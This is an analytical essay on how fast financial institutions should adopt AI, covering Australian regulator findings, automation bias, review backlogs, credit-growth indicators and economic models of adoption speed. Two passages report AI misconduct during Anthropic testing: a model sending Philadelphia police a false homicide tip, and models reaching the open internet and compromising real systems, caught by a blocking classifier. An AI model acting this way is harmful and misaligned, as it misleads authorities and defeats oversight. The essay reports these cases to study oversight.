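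The problem ASIC found at two smallish firms may have spread to the largest ones, but the findings don't establish that, because the two regulators examined different firms and asked different questions, and APRA gave no counts. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, ASIC's then chair, Joe Longo, said in March 2026 that the 2024 review had revealed a growing governance gap. But the review covered a single point in time, so it could not show growth, and in 2024 Longo had written more cautiously of "the potential for a governance gap".

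Newer work by the Actuaries Institute and the University of Technology Sydney also found AI governance lagging in financial services, but did not measure a trend. Martin (2026) reported the finding in September in *AI risk report warns financial services against tick-box governance*. ASIC will also review how banks use AI and how this affects customers, according to iTnews' *ASIC to review banking sector AI use and customer impacts*. If ASIC repeats some of its earlier questions, Australia will have two comparable measurements of the gap.

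In the media release for its 2024 findings, ASIC said that firms should have adequate governance in place before they deploy AI. A bank that followed this strictly would hold every AI use in its backlog until it had been reviewed, so adoption would slow to the speed of the reviewers. Neither ASIC nor APRA has required this. When APRA published its letter, it said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage", although it expected significant improvement.

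### What supervisors can see

Supervisors rarely check how the institutions they oversee use AI. In the FSB survey from early 2025, fewer than half of the authorities collected monitoring data on AI every year, and none collected it more often.

Yearly surveys are less useful when adoption is rising quickly, because the figures may be badly out of date before anyone acts on them. Among large American businesses, adoption has recently risen by 15 percentage points a year. More frequent data exist, such as the US Census Bureau's fortnightly survey, but the FSB notes that this survey covers the largest financial institutions unevenly.

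The authorities knew least about some of the dangers that depend on many institutions at once. Few collected data on market correlations. Some had asked firms to rank that risk against others, which shows what firms worry about but not whether their models would all sell the same bonds. An authority can't learn this by reviewing one firm at a time.

Respondents blamed cost, limited staff, inconsistent definitions and their lack of remit over many AI suppliers. Slower adoption would ease the staffing problem but not the other three. Most of the authorities planned to collect more data, so they may well be better informed now than in early 2025.

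In their list of AI features that can worsen systemic risk, Cecchetti and colleagues put the difficulty of monitoring first. They checked each feature against five sources of such risk:

- institutions that owe money on demand but hold assets that are slow to sell
- many institutions being exposed to the same shock
- links through which one institution's losses reach others
- services that have no ready substitute
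- borrowing, which magnifies booms and busts

They linked monitoring difficulty to all five, and supplier concentration and model uniformity to four each. For example, if supervisors can't see which firms depend on a service, they may not learn until a crisis that it has no substitute.

This is a weaker result than a ranking suggests. It counts connections, and Cecchetti and colleagues say that it takes no account of how intense each risk is, so a feature with two connections could be more dangerous than one with four. Their executive summary nonetheless introduces the features "in order of importance". (Google's NotebookLM produced the first draft of that summary, and they then edited it extensively.)

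They also attribute the difficulty mainly to the complexity of AI systems, which even the developers may not fully understand. Someone examining a model will learn more in a month than in a day, but may still be unable to explain why it turned down a particular customer. So oversight capacity depends on methods as well as staff numbers, and slower adoption would help with methods only if researchers used the extra time to improve them.

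### Why a human check may catch little

Many institutions rely on a "human in the loop", a person who checks what the AI does before or after it takes effect. Most firms in ASIC's review said that most of their models had one, but the person's role varied widely. At some firms a person made each decision, using the model's output as one input, while at others someone only reviewed exceptions or tested the model occasionally.

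Even a person who sees every decision may add little because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without properly weighing other evidence. Cecchetti and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Klingbeil and colleagues, who found that people relied too heavily on advice they knew came from an AI. They followed it even when it conflicted with other information they had and with their own interests.

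Over-trust seems to build up with experience. Cecchetti and colleagues summarise research in which people begin more sceptical of an algorithm than of another person, but once they trust it, they tend to do so blindly and supervise it less. They also lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a human when they see it make a mistake.

A supervisor would find it hard to tell from results whether employees are checking an AI's recommendations. Suppose an AI that assesses insurance claims is right 99% of the time. An employee who approves all its recommendations without reading them will also be right 99% of the time, and will finish sooner than a careful colleague. The difference shows only in the other 1% of claims, or when conditions change and the AI starts making more mistakes.

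Automation bias could make either fast or slow adoption riskier. Fast adoption can leave a reviewer with a backlog of 800 and an obvious reason to trust the model and move on. But if trust grows with every month of good results, slow adoption gives it longer to grow, and an institution that has used a model without trouble for eight years may check it less carefully than one that installed it last spring. None of the evidence here compares fast and slow adopters, so the net effect is unknown.

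AI agents add a problem of volume. Breeden said in her June speech that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do is "unlikely to be realistic", and suggested that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be needed. If an agent takes one action a second and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, a bank would need 30 people to check a single agent's work over an eight-hour day.

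Slower integration can't reduce the number of checkers, which depends on how fast the agent operates. The bank would still need 30 if it had spent ten years introducing the agent. The bank has to decide which actions need a person's approval and find another way to control the rest. APRA expects human involvement only in high-risk decisions.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

An institution can keep a full record of what its AI does and still be slow to notice a mistake. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

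Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after its AI sent them a false homicide tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, wrote that the company did not find out for more than two months, so most of the delay came before anyone there knew about the tip. The tip doesn't seem to have diverted police resources.

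Anthropic builds these models and employs people to study how they misbehave, so most banks would probably have done no better. The mistake was also easy to miss, because sending a form to an outside website causes no error message and no loss in the sender's accounts. If the tip had been a false report that a customer had defaulted on a payment, that customer might have been unable to borrow for those 81 days.

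The case is weaker evidence about pace, because it happened in a developer's own work rather than at an institution that had adopted AI for its business, and nothing published about it shows that Anthropic would have noticed sooner if it had been running fewer tests. It does show that an unreviewed use-month can be a real gap in knowledge, even at a company with unusual expertise.

### Ways to raise review capacity

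If people can't check AI fast enough, AI could do some of the checking. Anthropic has already used this approach on its own models. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company went through 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude had reached the open internet and then compromised real systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later, far larger search. A person reading one transcript a minute would need about 4,000 working years to read that many.

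Those searches came after the event, but software can also act in time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspect. It watches for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If a similar program flagged one in a thousand of the trading or payment agent's 28,800 daily actions, one employee could review the 29 or so flagged each day.

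Supervisors could do something similar. Breeden thinks AI should transform how central banks monitor risk, for example by combining many kinds of data or by simulating the financial system in a "digital twin". This might be especially useful for market correlations, because a simulation can include many firms at once.

AI review is limited because the reviewer may share the blind spots of the system it checks. Language models often make the same mistakes, so a second model is a weaker check than a second opinion normally is. A classifier also finds only the kinds of problems its designers built it to detect. The institution must check the reviewing software as well, although one program that screens 1,000 uses adds only one item to the queue.

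Firms can also review the most important uses first. The FSB recommends monitoring in proportion to risk, and APRA wants firms to match it to how critical each use is. In the ten-month rollout, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 uses account for 80% of the potential harm. Ten of these arrive each month, so a team that can do 20 reviews a month can review all ten as they arrive and has ten reviews left for the others. The backlog still peaks at 800 uses, but they account for about 18% of the potential harm, compared with 80% if the team had reviewed everything in order of arrival.

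This is a strong reply for a bank that knows what its AI does, because the approach removes most of the danger from a rapid rollout without slowing it. But judging how important a use is is already part of reviewing it. If the bank wrongly classes 20 of the 100 dangerous uses as minor, the share of potential harm in the backlog rises from 18% to about 31%. The firm that ASIC found with a "black box" had rated none of its uses, and the authorities in the FSB's survey said that assessing how critical an AI service is requires a deep understanding of a firm's operations.

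A tool's importance can also change after the review, as when staff who used it to draft letters start using it to decide which customers get them. Some uses matter only in combination. A model that summarises company news may be a minor convenience at each of forty investment funds but still cause all of them to sell on the same morning.

APRA criticised firms for relying on a small sample of a model's outputs checked at one moment, which is weak evidence about a model that changes over time. A bank could accept that criticism and still choose which uses to examine first, as long as it kept monitoring the important ones afterwards.

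The remaining reply is that the bank could hire more reviewers. It needs 1,000 reviews whatever the pace. At $10,000 each, they cost $10 million whether ten people do them over 50 months or 50 people do them over ten. Adopting in ten months instead of 50 gives the bank 20,000 more use-months, which add up to $20 million if each is worth $1,000. The bank would be better off adopting fast and hiring the extra reviewers, even if every review cost twice as much.

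The bank may not be able to find enough reviewers. APRA's findings suggest that people able to assess AI are already scarce in Australia's largest institutions, and if every bank expands its review team at once, they will compete for the same few specialists. Training also takes time. If the bank decides to double its team on the first day of the ten-month rollout, but the new staff need a year before they can review anything, it accumulates about 12,800 unreviewed use-months. The total would be 7,500 if the new staff were ready from the start and 20,000 if the bank hired nobody.

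So late hiring achieves a little over half of what early hiring would have. A public authority may do worse, because it usually has to win a bigger budget before it can recruit. The case for limiting adoption to what reviewers can handle is therefore strongest where qualified people are hard to find or slow to train, and weak where an institution could pay for more of them.

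## Why bank supervisors treat fast growth as a warning sign

Lending also depends on experienced loan officers, who take years to train. A bank that doubles its loans in two years has to judge many more borrowers, but it can't double its number of experienced officers as quickly. Frame, McLemore and Mihov note in *Haste Makes Waste* that in 2018 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US, described excessive growth as "an effective early indicator of potential future problems in banks". Lending is the clearest case in which a rate of growth became a separate risk variable, so it gives some idea of what it would take to treat the pace of AI integration the same way.

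### Credit growth and crises since 1870

In *Credit Booms Gone Bust*, Schularick and Taylor (2012) collected figures on bank lending in 14 developed countries from 1870 to 2008. They tested whether inflation-adjusted loan growth over the previous five years helped to predict a financial crisis. The chance of a crisis in a given country and year was just under 4%, or about one in 25. Where lending had grown one standard deviation faster, or about seven percentage points a year, the chance was 2.8 points higher, or about one in 15.

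The effect is large, but forecasts based on it are crude. Researchers often score a warning signal by the chance that it is higher before a randomly chosen crisis than in a randomly chosen quiet year. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect signal 1. In Schularick and Taylor's study, loan growth scored 0.72, or 0.65 when they forecast the years after 1983 using only earlier data.

Crises were somewhat more common when the ratio of loans to GDP was high, but adding that ratio to the model hardly changed the effect of growth. This suggests that growth was not just standing in for the level of debt. However, crises tend to hit many countries in the same years, so the data contain fewer independent tests than the number of crises suggests. Someone who thinks the pace of AI integration matters would want to find a similar result for AI.

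### The credit-to-GDP gap

Regulators use a relative of the growth rate, the credit-to-GDP gap:

Gap = (credit / GDP × 100) − long-run trend of that ratio

Credit here means the debts of households and businesses outside finance. The trend for any date is a smooth curve through the ratio's values up to that date. If credit outgrows the economy at its usual rate, the trend rises too and the gap stays small. The gap becomes large when credit grows unusually fast for several years, so it measures accumulated excess growth, something between a level and a pace.

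The gap guides the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up during credit booms so that they can absorb losses afterwards and keep lending. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) suggests no buffer if the gap is 2 percentage points or less, and a buffer of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets if it is 10 or more. (Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more.) Between those points:

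Buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

The committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published British figures showing how this would have worked before the crisis that began in the third quarter of 2007.

| Quarter | Credit as % of GDP | Trend | Gap | Suggested buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003, third | 118.9 | 119.8 | −0.9 | 0% |
| 2004, third | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
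| 2006, first | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| 2007, second | 145.5 | 134.6 | 10.9 | 2.5% |
| 2009, first | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

In early 2006, a British bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would have needed about £1.3 billion of extra capital. The gap passed 2 three years before the crisis, early enough for banks to have raised the capital. But it was still rising in 2009, when banks needed to use their capital. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis found that the gap works best for deciding when to build the buffer, and that credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, are better for deciding when to release it.

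The committee examined 24 banking crises. In the year before each crisis, the gap averaged 17 points for the nine most severe, 10 for nine others with domestic causes and just under 3 for six that came from abroad. The committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 with these crises in mind, so their good fit partly results from that choice.

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014), in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, compared six indicators of banking crises in 26 countries between 1980 and 2012. The credit-to-GDP gap gave the best warning two to five years ahead, while the share of income going to debt payments did better closer to the crisis. Credit growth alone did worse than either. Several consecutive years of fast growth are probably a more reliable sign of trouble than one.

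The buffer does not limit how fast banks lend. The Basel Committee describes any slowing of credit as a "positive side benefit" of making banks safer. Banks can also respond without lending less. *Banks and capital requirements*, by Aldasoro, Barth and colleagues, found that when a country raised its buffer, banks bought more credit default swaps, a form of insurance, on their loans to firms there.

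### Where the gap misled

The gap gave no warning of some crises because they came from exposure to other countries. Germany's gap averaged −11 in the year before its 2007 crisis, and Japan's averaged −6 in the year before its 2008 crisis. The gap can also warn far too early. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis report that it signalled danger in the Netherlands from 1998 to 2004, but the crisis came in 2008.

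A past boom can distort the gap for many years. Spain's gap was −26.8 at the end of 2025, according to Funcas' *Cuando el crédito se adelanta a las crisis* (2026), but the trend used to calculate it still reflects the huge boom before 2008 and the long fall in debt after it. This can make it seem that Spanish lending could grow for years before anyone needed to worry. Spain's central bank considers the measure inadequate on its own, and its preferred version was only −2.4. Banco de España's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) put Spain's cyclical risk in mid-2025 at an intermediate level.

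The credit-to-GDP gap is also less reliable when the data series is short. Slovakia's central bank, NBS, published a gap of −12.27 for March 2026 but noted that the series was too short for the figure to be meaningful for setting the buffer. The usual rule is to have at least ten years of data. In emerging economies, where Drehmann and Tsatsaronis had at most ten crises to study, the gap was barely better than chance at predicting crises more than three years ahead.

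Some economists object to the method. Repullo and Saurina argued that the credit-to-GDP gap tends to rise when GDP growth falls, so relying on it could make banks raise capital in a recession. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis replied that the correlation is weak, and that it disappears once they leave out crises and periods when the buffer would have been zero. Edge and Meisenzahl pointed out that later data can greatly change the estimated trend. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis replied that a gap calculated with hindsight predicts crises no better, except less than a year ahead. According to Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap*, Drehmann and James Yetman have since acknowledged in a paper that the calculation can create "spurious dynamics", but they also found problems with the proposed fixes.

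These criticisms have led regulators to rely less on the gap, even though it is the best-studied growth measure in finance. They still use it, but as one piece of evidence among several. Under the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), authorities must calculate and publish the gap, but it need not play "a dominant role" in their decisions.

### Banks that grew faster than their rivals

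National figures can't show whether fast lending caused the losses or whether good times encouraged lending and then ended for some other reason. *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2016) avoids much of this problem by comparing 664 American banks with one another in the same years, from 1972 to 2013.

In one study that sorted banks by loan growth over three years, shares in the fastest-growing quarter returned 7.4 percentage points a year less over the next three years than shares in the slowest-growing quarter. The difference was 5.4 points after adjusting for other traits that affect share returns, such as a bank's size. Neither recessions nor mergers explained the result. Growth in assets other than loans did not predict returns.

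Habitually reckless banks do not fully explain the pattern. Of the 596 banks in this comparison, 256 were in the fastest-growing quarter of banks at one time and the slowest at another, and comparing each bank with itself gave slightly stronger results.

At first, the fast growers were more profitable than the slow growers and set aside less money for bad loans. Three years later both comparisons had reversed, and stock analysts' forecasts had been too optimistic. A supervisor who looked only at current losses would have judged the slow growers to be the riskier banks.

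Frame and colleagues studied operational losses, which are closer to the kind of loss AI might cause. These losses come from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events, and include fraud and misconduct. Using confidential supervisory data on 376,443 such losses at 38 large US banking groups between 2001 and 2018, they found that when a group's assets grew one standard deviation faster, its losses per dollar of assets were 23.8% higher. They held the group's size constant, so this too is an effect of growth separate from size. Their examples include Wells Fargo, whose growth the Federal Reserve capped after a scandal over accounts opened without customers' knowledge.

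### Why fast lending went wrong

A bank that wants to grow quickly has to win borrowers from its rivals or lend to people they turned down. The easiest way is to charge too little for the risk. Fahlenbrach and colleagues note that investors can't tell at first whether a bank is growing because it has found good borrowers or because its loans are too cheap.

Checks also weaken when banks grow fast. In a model by Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, banks lower their standards when demand for loans rises, because screening applicants becomes less valuable to them. Managers may also reward loan officers for volume, which encourages risks that head office can't see. At the banks Frame and colleagues studied, operational losses rose with the number of employees, mostly after the fastest hiring. This fits the idea that managers struggled to supervise and integrate so many new people.

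Berger and Udell found that a bank's commercial lending grew faster the longer it had been since its last wave of bad loans. Staff who had dealt with defaults left or forgot how to handle them, and their successors had seen only good years.

Fast growth also makes a bank's loans look safer than they are, because new loans have had little time to fail. Suppose that every loan lasts three years and 3% of loans fail in the third. A bank that lends $100 million a year has $300 million outstanding and $3 million of failures, a loss rate of 1%. Another bank makes equally good loans but doubles its lending each year, from $100 million to $200 million and then $400 million. By the third year it has $700 million outstanding and the same $3 million of failures, so its loss rate is 0.43%, less than half the first bank's.

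It is less clear that fast growth itself caused the losses. If a bank grows because it underprices its loans, the underpricing causes both the growth and the losses, and a cap on growth would reduce the number of bad loans without improving their quality. Fahlenbrach and colleagues can't fully separate honest optimism from bad incentives or deliberate concealment. Frame and colleagues have somewhat better evidence that growth is a cause, because losses also rose after mergers and when they used hiring at similar banks to isolate growth that did not start with the bank's own problems. Whether growth causes losses hardly matters when it is used only as a warning sign, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to reduce risk by slowing growth.

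### Whether AI adoption meets the same conditions

Credit growth became a usable risk variable because researchers had long records, an agreed measure, many crises to test it on, and evidence that it helped predict trouble even after accounting for the level of debt. The credit-to-GDP gap also widened early enough before crises for banks to act. AI adoption meets none of these conditions yet.

| Condition | Bank lending | AI adoption |
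|---|---|---|
| Long record | Annual data from 1870 | Less than a year of US Census Bureau data with unchanged wording |
| Agreed measure | Money lent, relative to GDP | Estimates from a quarter to nearly nine-tenths, depending on the definition |
| Many failures | Roughly 50 crises in Schularick and Taylor's data | No financial crisis caused by AI adoption |
| Predicts beyond the level | Yes, for countries and for banks | Untested |
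| Early warning | Two to five years for the gap | Unknown |

No series on AI adoption is comparable to the credit data, and there is no record of AI crises to test one against. If supervisors applied the ten-year rule to the Census Bureau's question, they would have to wait until late 2035. They could agree on a measure sooner by defining integration and requiring banks to report it. Public lists of AI incidents are a poor substitute for a record of failures, because they rely heavily on press reports and rarely include how many institutions used the same system without trouble. Frame and colleagues warn that press-based data on bank losses miss many events, including large ones.

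Separating pace from level may be the hardest condition to meet. Countries have been through many credit booms, some starting from high debt and some from low, but AI adoption has risen only once, almost everywhere at the same time. In the first half of an S-shaped adoption curve, the level and the pace rise together, so if accidents also increased, researchers could not tell from national figures whether the level or the pace was responsible.

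Only some of the reasons fast lending went wrong apply to AI. Inadequate review applies most closely, since a bank's reviewers can fall behind new AI uses much as its credit staff fall behind new loans. Inexperience also applies fairly well, because few of today's AI systems have been used through a recession in their current role. The rising number of weak borrowers has no obvious equivalent. A bank may try AI on less suitable tasks after it has used up the good ones, but it would eventually reach those tasks at any speed, and the model doesn't get worse as it serves more customers.

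Debt also does harm in a way that software doesn't, because borrowers must repay even if their income falls. A bank can't undo a bad loan it made two years ago, but it can switch off a bad AI system the same day if it still has something to replace it with. AI models can also improve after a bank installs them. The lending evidence therefore makes it plausible that the pace of AI integration matters, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect.

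### A study of fast and slow adopters

A study of individual institutions would not have to wait for a crisis. Frame and colleagues' work is a good template. Supervisors would follow a few hundred banks that use the same models, with the same tools and computing budgets, for the same kinds of work. Each bank would report how many AI uses it had every quarter and every incident above a fixed cost. Researchers would then estimate:

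Incidents per 1,000 use-months = a + b × pace + c × level + other factors

Pace is the growth in the number of uses over the past year, and the other factors include the bank's size and the state of the economy. If b, the coefficient on pace, is clearly above zero, faster adopters have more incidents for the same amount of use. Adding the number of reviewers per use would show how much of the effect comes from weak oversight.

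Such a study would need a total of roughly 700 incidents across two groups with equal AI use to have an 80% chance of detecting a 24% higher incident rate among fast adopters, about the difference that Frame and colleagues found. That could mean following 350 banks, with one incident a year each, for two years. The study would need more incidents if they came in clusters, and it should probably run longer anyway, because new AI uses, like new loans, may take time to fail.

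Banks that check little will find few of their own mistakes, so the most careless adopters could look the safest. To correct for this, outside reviewers would have to examine a random sample of decisions at every bank.

Another difficulty is that banks choose their own pace, so those that adopt AI quickly may differ in other ways, such as having better staff or managers who care less about risk. A large bank could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which branches receive a system at once and which receive it over two years. Mergers offer a rougher test, since a bank bought by a heavy user of AI may have to adopt its systems on the buyer's timetable.

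Even a well-run study of this kind would miss the danger of many institutions failing together. If a flaw in a shared model hit fast and slow adopters on the same day, both groups would record an incident and the difference between them would be zero. Measuring that danger would require enough crises to compare whole countries or industries that adopted AI at different speeds, as Schularick and Taylor did with credit.

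## What economic models say about the best speed of adoption

Nobody has data like that for AI, so economists use models instead. They make assumptions about what AI earns, what harm it might do and how people would find out about that harm, then work out which speed of adoption does the most good. Their answers range from waiting for decades to adopting at once. Much of the disagreement comes from whether they assume people learn about harm by waiting or by using the technology.

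### A two-period example

Suppose that a country can adopt an AI system now, in the next period or never. Full adoption earns 10 a period if the system is safe, which has a probability of 0.8, and loses 60 if it is harmful. Adopting it in half of all institutions halves the gain or loss. The expected result of full adoption in the first period is:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4

A country that had to make one permanent decision would reject the system. But by the second period it may know whether the system is harmful, and can drop it if so. The table shows the expected total over both periods for three ways the country might find out.

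| How the truth comes out | Wait | Start with a 10% pilot | Adopt fully at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| With time alone | 8 | 7.6 | 4 |
| Any harm shows with a probability equal to the share adopting | 0 | −0.4 | 4 |
| A 10% pilot is enough to reveal it for certain | 0 | 7.6 | 4 |

In the first row, the country should wait, because it learns just as much by waiting and avoids the expected loss of 4. In the second row, it would learn nothing by waiting, and a pilot would usually miss the harm. It should therefore adopt fully, accepting the expected loss to gain an average of 8 afterwards. In the third row, it should run a pilot, which has an expected loss of only 0.4 and shows whether adoption is harmful.

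The system has the same capabilities in all three rows. Only the way people learn about it differs, and this changes the best speed of adoption from zero to full.

### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, developed a full model of the case in the first row. In it, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, such as a wave of AI-aided cyberattacks, and some sectors using it will then be unable to return to the old one. Their example is schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that students were learning less.

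Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet. Every quiet year lowers it:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Here λ is the rate at which a disaster arrives if there is going to be one, and μ is the probability that there will be one. Acemoglu and Lensman set λ at 0.05 per year, which means an average wait of 20 years, and start μ at 20%. If no disaster occurs, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

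A sector should adopt once the gain today exceeds the expected loss from a disaster it can't escape:

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Q_O and Q_N are the qualities of the old and new technologies, and g_O and g_N are the rates at which they improve. α is how well the new technology suits the sector, δ is the damage it would do there, η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, and ρ is the discount rate. If every sector could switch back, η and the right-hand side would both be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better.

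In their illustration, half of the adopting sectors can't switch back to the old technology, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and the old technology improves by 2% a year. The best path then reaches full adoption in about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and in almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Their numbers also give the rest of the path, in years from the start.

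| Annual improvement of the new technology | First sector adopts | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 18 | 35 | 43 |
| 3.8% | 9 | 48 | 59 |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption of a faster-improving technology should start sooner but finish later. The technology becomes worth using earlier, but they assume that damage grows with its quality, so the sectors that can't give it up would suffer more. A more capable technology can therefore call for slower adoption, so capability alone doesn't determine the best pace.

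The dates deserve little weight, because the two technologies start out equally good and a sector gives up almost nothing by waiting in the early years. The slower path also depends heavily on how close the growth rate is to the discount rate of 4%. At 3.8% growth, permanent damage counts for 500 times its first-year amount, compared with about 71 times at 2.6%. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the parameters are.

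The model also explains why firms might adopt too fast. A firm weighs only the damage it would suffer itself. In the model's second illustration, the private damage is the square root of the social damage, so where society would lose five times a sector's output, the firm would lose only 2.2 times. Under the model's formula, firms then complete adoption after about 31 years instead of 43, or 40 instead of 59.

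These results depend on the assumption that learning is independent of adoption. A disaster is as likely to happen, and to be detected, when no sector uses the technology as when every sector does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before the technology is widespread. That seems reasonable for disinformation or cyberattacks, which researchers can study in advance, but much less so for a credit model that fails in a recession, because nobody learns how banks cope with the failure until some of them are using the model.

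### Learning by using

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaced that assumption with the one in the second row of the example. If a share x of institutions adopts AI in the first period and it is harmful, the harm shows with probability x. If no harm appears, the probability that AI is harmful falls from μ to:

μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

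In the example, μ starts at 20%. If nothing goes wrong, it falls to 11% when half of the institutions adopt, but only to 18% when a tenth do.

When a country can reverse adoption, it should adopt fully as long as:

μ ≤ (1 + β)b / (d + βb)

Here b is the benefit per period, d is the damage if AI is harmful, and β is the weight on the second period. (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in its proof give a plus.) In the example, a harmful system still produces its benefit of 10 while doing 70 of damage, so b = 10 and d = 70. With β = 1, the limit is 25%. Without learning, it would be b/d, or about 14%, so the chance to learn justifies taking a bigger risk.

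The results change if adoption is irreversible. The table shows the best share to adopt in the first period, assuming the same benefits and damage.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by using, reversible | Learning by using, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 15% | 0% | 100% | 47% |
| 20% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At 10%, the country would adopt AI fully if it could learn nothing, but the prospect of learning makes it keep AI out of a quarter of its institutions. At 15%, it would refuse AI if it could learn nothing, but the prospect of learning makes it try AI in nearly half of them. So when adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn by using AI slows adoption in an optimistic country and speeds it up in a mildly pessimistic one.

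The case for Gans's assumption is that many harms involve how people react to AI. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a chatbot writes a good essay, but not whether students stop learning to write once they all have chatbots.

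The weak point in Gans's model is the assumption that a single period of full use reveals everything. An AI system that fails only in a recession could run for several years in full use without trouble. If full adoption in the example exposed the harm only half the time, the expected total would fall from 4 to −2, and the country should not adopt at all.

Learning by using can also make private adoption too slow. In *Information Design for Social Learning with Patient Agents*, Lyu and Liao (2026) study people who arrive one after another and can either adopt a new technology or watch what happens to others. People tend to wait, because early adopters bear the risk while everyone shares the information. In the second row of the example, a bank that adopts first expects 4, but a rival that watches it for one period expects 8. This incentive to wait counteracts Acemoglu and Lensman's externality,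 in which firms hurry because others bear part of the damage. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the type of harm, since a bank can more easily see a rival lose money on bad loans than see the rival's customers being misled.

### When a small start teaches enough

In practice, people learn both from use and from the passage of time. Gans himself favoured more small-scale experiments over a pause in AI development when he wrote for the general public, in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*. The 10% pilot in the third row is an experiment of this kind. It doesn't have to be perfect, but it does have to be fairly reliable. If harm that full adoption would expose for certain has a chance p of showing in the pilot, the expected total is:

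−0.4 + 8 − 12 × (1 − p)

This exceeds the 4 from immediate full adoption only if p is above 70%. Below about 37% the pilot is worse than doing nothing.

Running a pilot for longer can make its results more reliable. In a model by Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2025), people who have already adopted a durable product keep discovering how it performs, so the amount others can learn depends on how many users there are and how long they have had it. For example, 100 institutions using an AI system for five years and 500 using it for one year both provide 500 institution-years of experience. The smaller group is preferable if adopters can't go back, because a bad outcome leaves only 100 institutions stuck with the system. The larger group provides the same amount of experience four years sooner, but one year of use won't reveal a harm that takes several years to develop.

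*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) is the most general treatment so far and allows for both kinds of learning at once. In its model, a firm decides each period how far to scale up a technology, and can't scale it back. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares too little about harm or too much about gains. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or how far its interests differ from society's.

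Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule gives the regulator a better worst-case outcome than a limit set at the path she would choose with her own information and revised as news comes in. The firm is free to choose any path below the limit. A firm that is less cautious than society will hold back only if it has seen a reason to, and that reason would usually have made the regulator cautious too. On average, society then does at least as well as if she had run the technology herself. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is also the only rule with that guarantee that she would have no reason to abandon later.

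This is the most direct support that theory offers for limiting speed, but it isn't specific to adoption, because the "level" in the model can be the scale of either deployment or development. The proof would equally support a limit on how fast capability grows. The model also doesn't estimate the right speed, and a regulator would need far better adoption figures than any now available to work it out.

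### Slowing down a safe technology

Speed can matter even when everyone knows what a technology does and it causes no accidents. Workers who lose their jobs to it need time to find others. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, modelled an economy where a new technology takes over some occupations and the people in them can move only gradually. Everyone may be better off in the end, but displaced workers earn less in the meantime. The best temporary tax on using the technology is:

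τ = Σ (W/m) × (χ/χ̄ − 1) × (−∂ ln w / ∂ ln k)

The sum runs over all occupations. W is the total pay in an occupation and m is spending on the technology. The second factor compares the value to society of an extra dollar for that occupation's workers (χ) with the average for everyone (χ̄). The last factor measures how much those workers' wage, w, falls when use of the technology, k, rises. The tax disappears as workers leave the affected occupations.

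Lehr and Restrepo applied this to the automation of routine jobs in the United States from 1985. Only 2.7% of the affected workers left such jobs each year, so about three-quarters were still in them after a decade. Their incomes fell by 12% by 2000 and took until 2025 to recover. The formula gives a tax of 7.5–10% in the first decade, which then declines, reaching 1% by 2020 in the fastest phase-out scenario. With this tax, the affected workers' welfare would have risen by up to 1% instead of falling by 1–3%.

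Lehr and Restrepo distinguish slower use of automation from slower technical progress. Slowing use a little costs little, because the first firms to hold back are those that would have gained least. A firm that would have spent $100 on software to save $101 in wages loses only a dollar. Slower progress makes the software worse for every firm that still wants it, including those that would have saved $200. In their model, Lehr and Restrepo found no benefit from slower progress in automation, even without a tax on the use of automation. With the best tax in place, faster progress always made people better off.

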